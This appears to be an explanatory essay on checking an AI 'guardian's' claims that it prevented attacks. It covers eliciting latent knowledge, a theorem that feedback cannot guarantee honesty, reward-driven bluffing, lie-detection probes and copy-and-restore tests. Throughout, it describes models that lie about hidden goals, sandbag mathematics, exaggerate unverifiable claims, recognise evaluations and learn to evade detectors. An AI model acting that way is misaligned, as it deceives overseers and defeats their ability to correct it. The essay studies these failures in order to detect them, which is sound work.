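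The principals should ask the guardian for a probability rather than a yes or no. The paper counts an answer as honest if it is the one the agent considers most probable, so a guardian that was 51 per cent sure of the release and one that was 99 per cent sure could both honestly say "They would have done it." If a well-calibrated guardian gives a probability of 70 per cent for each of 100 claims, about 30 of them are false, and the guardian does not know which.

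Such a probability could still be very useful. Suppose the principals put the chance of a release at 30 per cent, and the guardian reports 80 per cent. If they are 90 per cent sure that the report is honest and well calibrated, and would keep their own estimate if it were not, their estimate should rise to 75 per cent (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3). If they are only 50 per cent sure, it should rise to 55 per cent.

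### An AI that says what its examiners would think

In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to train an AI to report its beliefs about facts that the person asking cannot observe. In their main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The AI may know that the diamond is gone, but people who see only the camera feed would reward it for saying that the diamond is safe.

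Training might produce an honest reporter, which says what it believes, or a simulator, which works out what its human examiners would conclude and says that. Both systems give the same answer whenever the examiners are right.

Developers could train a guardian on old cases in which the police ignored a suspicious group and later learned whether it attacked. An honest reporter and a simulator of investigators' judgments could both get perfect marks. But if somebody planted messages that made a harmless group look murderous, and the guardian could detect the deception, the honest reporter would report that the group was harmless, while the simulator would report that it was about to attack, because investigators who read the messages would think so.

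*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves that feedback on an AI's answers cannot guarantee an honest reporter, even if the feedback is always correct. The proof runs as follows:

1. Consider two goals an agent might have: giving the most probable answer, and giving the answer that the evaluator would give.
2. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, both goals lead to the same answers there.
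3. A capable agent that always pursues the second goal therefore gets perfect marks. A training method that might produce any agent with perfect marks might produce this one.
4. If the evaluator would make a mistake in some situation outside the training, the agent will repeat that mistake instead of reporting its own best guess.

The theorem assumes that the training method does not favor one agent over another when both perform equally well. It also assumes that the agent and its developers describe the world using the same variables, so that a question means the same thing to both. This makes the developers' task easier than it might be with a real guardian, which could have concepts that humans lack, just as Conitzer's ants could not have asked about the anteater farms.

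The paper's result is harsher when evaluators make predictable mistakes during training. Every fully capable agent then learns to repeat the mistakes, because that earns the most reward. If the investigators who mark a guardian's answers assume that anyone with extremist literature was about to attack, the guardian will learn to say so. Random mistakes do less damage, since an agent that cannot predict them may still do best by giving its honest opinion.

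### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that training might produce a simulator, but not how often, and nobody knows the actual rate. A method that produced an honest reporter 999 times in 1,000 would be consistent with the theorem, and many principals would accept those odds.

The argument depends largely on the assumption that training is indifferent between agents with perfect marks. If a method might produce any such agent, it clearly might produce a dishonest one, but real training methods favour some solutions over others. A simulator may be harder to learn because it has to model its examiners as well as the plotters. But if the examiners have simple habits, predicting them may be easier than working out the truth.

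In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained small language models to say whether a computer program had a bug. A model that answered "buggy" earned a reward only if it supplied an input on which the program failed. A model that answered "correct" earned a reward without any check, even if it was bluffing.

Let *b* be the reward for the unchecked answer, *r* the reward for a confirmed bug and *p* the chance that the model's example works. When the program has a bug, an honest attempt earns *pr* on average and a bluff earns *b*, so honesty should survive if *pr* is greater than *b*. One of the models succeeded in 73.5 per cent of its attempts before this training, so *r* had to be about 1.36 times *b*. The researchers tried seven set-ups, including some with logic problems and school mathematics. Honesty never collapsed when *r* was above the threshold, and in six of the seven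 it collapsed when *r* was low enough.

Larger rewards for honest answers did not always help. When *pr* was three times *b*, the two models that judged programs each labeled about half of the correct ones as buggy.

A guardian may have its mandate renewed for an unchecked claim that it prevented an attack. Governments could try to offset this incentive by rewarding the guardian for admitting that a group was harmless, but if they overdid it, they might teach it to deny preventing real attacks.

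The theorem applies only to training methods that depend on an agent's behaviour. Developers who could look inside two systems with identical answers might be able to keep the honest one. The paper suggests using such inspections to provide feedback during training.

### A predictor with no stake in the answer

Bengio and colleagues instead propose "Scientist AI", a probability estimator that would take no actions and have nothing to gain from any particular answer.

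The system's training data would separate facts from claims. A direct measurement counts as a fact. If an informer says that a group has a pathogen, the data record only that he said so. The system then has to consider the truth of his statement as one possible explanation for why he made it. This should discourage it from simply repeating what people tend to say.

The system learns to approximate the probabilities that Bayes' rule would give for a fixed dataset. It can predict the effects of its own answers, but developers never reward it for those effects. They are also not allowed to choose between two versions of it based on which one's answers led to better results. When people use the system, a separate program withholds any answer that it predicts would raise the probability of a specified harm too much.

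The safety proof concerns the chance that training nevertheless produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the odds of the specified harm above an agreed limit even with these precautions. It sorts all possible predictors into bands according to how well they score in training. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts, and *C* the most by which training can multiply that share within a band. Then

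chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

If one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training could multiply that proportion by at most 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous one would be no more than one in a million. But these figures are invented, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute the real ones.

They argue that *R* should be tiny because a major harm would need many mistakes that fit together. In their example, a system that screens a chatbot's replies must wrongly approve 100 replies for each of 100 users. If one predictor in 100 made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share of predictors making all 10,000 would be 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem does not assume independence, and the mistakes of a predictor that had learned to deceive would not be independent, because they would share a cause. The case for a small *C* is that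 training does not reward deception, and so does not directly favour deceptive predictors. This argument is plausible but informal.

The bound offers little protection against a false claim of prevention, because a single wrong answer can produce one. For individual answers, principals would have to rely on the paper's separate argument that, with enough computing power, the system's answers should approach the ideal probabilities on most of the questions people ask. Those probabilities can still be misleading if the data are poor.

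The proposal also lacks a complete method for labelling the data as facts or claims; the paper only lists what such a method must achieve. The proposal would only partly solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, because the system might have beliefs that it cannot put into words. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which shares Ward as an author, states that its results also apply to systems of this kind.

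### Using the predictor as a witness

A guardian could not be a disinterested predictor, because it has to raid laboratories and stop attacks, and developers who reward it for preventing catastrophes are rewarding it for consequences. The principals would need a separate predictor, which they could ask how likely the plotters were to release the pathogen if nobody had intervened. That predictor would not offer certainty either, since Bengio and colleagues classify people's intentions as unobservable and say that anyone can generally only infer a probability.

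The argument requires data that nobody has selected in order to mislead, and a guardian that ran the sensors and archives could easily violate this condition. Labelling the data would help if it recorded "the guardian reported this reading" rather than the reading itself, because the witness could then consider whether the guardian was lying. If developers instead labelled the guardian's sensor readings as direct measurements, the witness would treat forged readings as facts.

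Even with the right labels, the witness would need independent records to learn how reliable the guardian is. Without them, the witness might judge that the guardian could make an equally convincing file for a real plot or an invented one, and so leave its estimate unchanged. This would disappoint an honest guardian, but the principals would learn that the file gave them no reason to believe the claim.

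The witness would also need to know how plotters behave when nobody stops them. Bengio and colleagues assume that the same causes operate in the past and the future. Under that assumption, the witness could learn how plotters behave from police archives that predate the guardian, as long as weapons and plotters had not changed much.

### Whether a forecasting record carries over

A good record of predictions is another reason to believe a speaker, and AI systems acquired one in 2026. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI bots on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain (*p* = 0.935). They had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still ranked individually above every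 bot.

Other competitions gave similar results. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best models had probably caught up with elite human forecasters on its benchmark. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on 20 August a bot led the summer Metaculus Cup and AI agents held five of the top ten places.

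Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that Metaculus questions are all short-term, which limits what anyone can conclude from them. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells human forecasts, but the point is fair. In the spring tournament, Metaculus scored 297 questions that resolved between January and May 2026. It could not score the question of whether these people would have released the pathogen if nobody had raided the laboratory, because that question will never resolve.

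A forecaster's record on resolved questions is still good evidence of skill. If a forecaster gives 90 per cent for each of 100 unrelated events, about 90 should happen, give or take 3. If only 70 do, the forecaster is clearly overconfident. If an AI could reliably predict which groups carry out their plans, its predictions about these plotters would probably be useful too. The inference is weaker if the plot is unlike anything in the record.

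The record is much weaker evidence of honesty, since a guardian could limit its exaggerations to questions whose answers nobody will learn. This wouldn't require a plan to deceive. A simulator, which says what its examiners would believe, would behave in much the same way, because its examiners are right about resolved questions and may be wrong about the others.

A guardian could be accurate only on questions it expects to be checked. Its principals could make this harder by hiding which questions those are. They might take old cases with known outcomes from sealed police archives, remove the dates and names, and mix them with current ones. A guardian that exaggerated whenever it suspected a real plot would then get some of the old cases wrong. The method fails if the guardian can tell the old cases from the current ones, which it easily could if it had planned the current raids itself.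 A witness that had no part in the raids would be easier to test this way.

### Oaths, polygraphs and copies

Governments have always had trouble keeping their own officials honest. Laws against lying deter only people who expect someone to prove the lie, and don't always deter them. In March 2013 James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, told a Senate committee that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. Three months later, documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that it did, but prosecutors never charged Clapper and he stayed in office until 2017.

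Polygraphs measure pulse, breathing and sweating, which respond to stress rather than to belief. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two of these tests while selling secrets to Moscow.

Inspectors general, officials with the power to read an agency's files and question its staff, have done better. In 2004 the CIA's inspector general reviewed the interrogation programme and found no evidence that the plots detainees had described were imminent. But inspectors depend on what officers wrote down or choose to tell them.

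People with full access to an AI could copy it, restore it to an earlier state, and ask it the same question under different conditions, none of which an inspector can do to an official. Nobody could return Hassan Ghul to his first day in custody and question him more gently, as investigators could have done with an AI, so the CIA's director could call it unknowable what Ghul would have said.

Suppose the principals restore a guardian to its state on the day before the raid, make 1,000 copies, and ask each one how likely the plotters are to release the pathogen if nobody acts. They tell half the copies that the answer will decide whether the guardian keeps its mandate, and the other half that it will not. If the average answer is 90 per cent in one half and 50 per cent in the other, the guardian's interests are affecting its answers. The principals could measure how much self-interest changed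 the forecast, whereas Boutilier's mayor had to guess how much the weather forecaster stood to gain.

If the figure is 80 per cent in both halves, the guardian may be honest or may have recognised the test. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that existing AI systems can sometimes tell when people are evaluating them and change their behaviour. A guardian could also lie consistently, and the principals would have to look inside the system to distinguish that from honesty.

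### Looking for lies inside a model

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, explain why reading a model's answers may not be enough. Asked what Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay, a model could produce the same plausible summary whether or not the study exists. Supervisors who lack the resources to check will reward both answers equally, so the reward cannot teach the model to give the summary only when the study exists. More resources would solve this problem for a study, but not for the unobserved part of a claim to have prevented something.

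In the researchers' tests, asking models how confident they were made matters worse, because the models expressed most confidence in plausible inventions. Measuring a model's uncertainty about each word as it wrote worked better. Given one sound answer and one bad one chosen at random, this measure would rank them correctly about 76 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It failed on invented citations, which the models produced with less uncertainty than real ones.

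Other researchers train probes, small programs that estimate from a model's internal activity whether it believes what it is saying. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts in which a reader could identify the lie from the text, for instance because the model contradicted a fact stated earlier. They then tested the probes on lies that no reader could detect from the text.

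For one test, the researchers used models that other developers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. They asked two models about a goal that only one of them had. Both gave the same denial, so one was lying and the other was honest. A probe could tell a random lie from a random honest denial 99.5 per cent of the time. Across eight models with different hidden goals, this figure was above 90 per cent for five, just over 80 per cent for two, and 63 per cent for a model that had learned to do badly at mathematics. The researchers suspect that this model did not believe it had the goal. When they showed it an example of its own behaviour, the figure rose to 93 per cent.

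The probes also detected lies that researchers had not planted. Chinese models often make false statements about politically sensitive subjects, and every type of probe separated these from truthful answers at least 98 per cent of the time on all but the smallest model tested. Probes may not always be necessary, though. Across the eight models with hidden goals, a simpler measure, based on how likely the model was to admit that it had not answered truthfully, did about as well on average.

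Such a test can fail when a model's behaviour depends on what it is told about the user. When researchers told one model that the user was a business customer, it secretly promoted a fictional company and denied doing so. A probe caught 94 per cent of these lies and wrongly flagged only 2 per cent of honest answers. For someone 50 per cent confident that a denial was honest, a clean result should have raised that confidence to about 94 per cent. When the researchers told the same model that the user was on a free plan, it behaved normally, and the probe flagged only 2 per cent of its denials. A clean result then gave no evidence about whether the model had the goal of promoting the company, because the probe flagged honest answers at the same rate. The model seems to have adopted a persona that did not believe it had this goal, so an inspector who tested only free-plan conversations would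 have found nothing wrong.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found more basic faults in eight earlier probes, each of which failed at least one of three tests. In one test, a model had to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, 13, appeared in round brackets, and a wrong answer, 11, appeared in square ones. Some probes preferred the wrong answer, apparently because they had learned to detect whether a model was following instructions rather than whether it was telling the truth.

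The problem of the honest reporter and the simulator also applies to the lie detector. If truth and obedience always coincide in the training data, a probe that detects either one scores perfectly. Researchers can fix a confusion like this once they think of it, and von Klinski and colleagues built a probe that passed all three tests. But researchers cannot be sure they have thought of every confusion, especially if a guardian has concepts they lack.

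Probes may also stop working if developers use them to train the model. Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave reported in 2025 that training a model with a lie detector can make it honest or teach it to evade the detector. It may be safer to keep some probes out of training and use them only for inspection. In one of Bottman and Oblomkov's logic tasks, a probe fitted before training could still identify the true answer after the model had learned to bluff.

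Hollinsworth and colleagues point out that a probe can only be as accurate as the model's own belief. A perfect probe would show that a guardian really believed there was an 80 per cent chance of a release, but the principals would still have to decide whether to trust the guardian's judgment. Its forecasting record would be the best evidence for that decision.

### Whether the advantage lies with the guardian

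There may be a difference in kind here, but one that favours the guardian. A government could never restore a spy chief to last Tuesday's state and question 1,000 copies, whereas this is routine with software. The ability to read the guardian's beliefs is a weaker case, because better brain scanners might one day do the same for people, which would make the difference one of degree.

This advantage depends on somebody other than the guardian holding a complete copy of it and controlling the computers that run the tests. Mason and Anand note that AI companies are tending to reveal less about how their models produce answers. A law could reverse that commercial choice, but a guardian's refusal to give access would be harder to reverse once it controlled the computers. A guardian that could modify itself also might not match the inspectors' copy.

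The evidence also comes from systems far less capable than a guardian. Probes have not stopped working on larger models so far, and in tests on covert actions by AI agents, Hollinsworth and colleagues found that probes did much worse on the smallest models. But researchers could score those tests because they already knew which statements were lies. They could plant beliefs in a guardian and check whether the probes found them, but they would have no independent way to know its own beliefs about forty strangers.

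Governments could not count on one of a guardian's copies to leak the truth, as Snowden did, so they would rely heavily on their tools for reading the guardian. They would need to test those tools and secure their access to the guardian before giving it the power to refuse.
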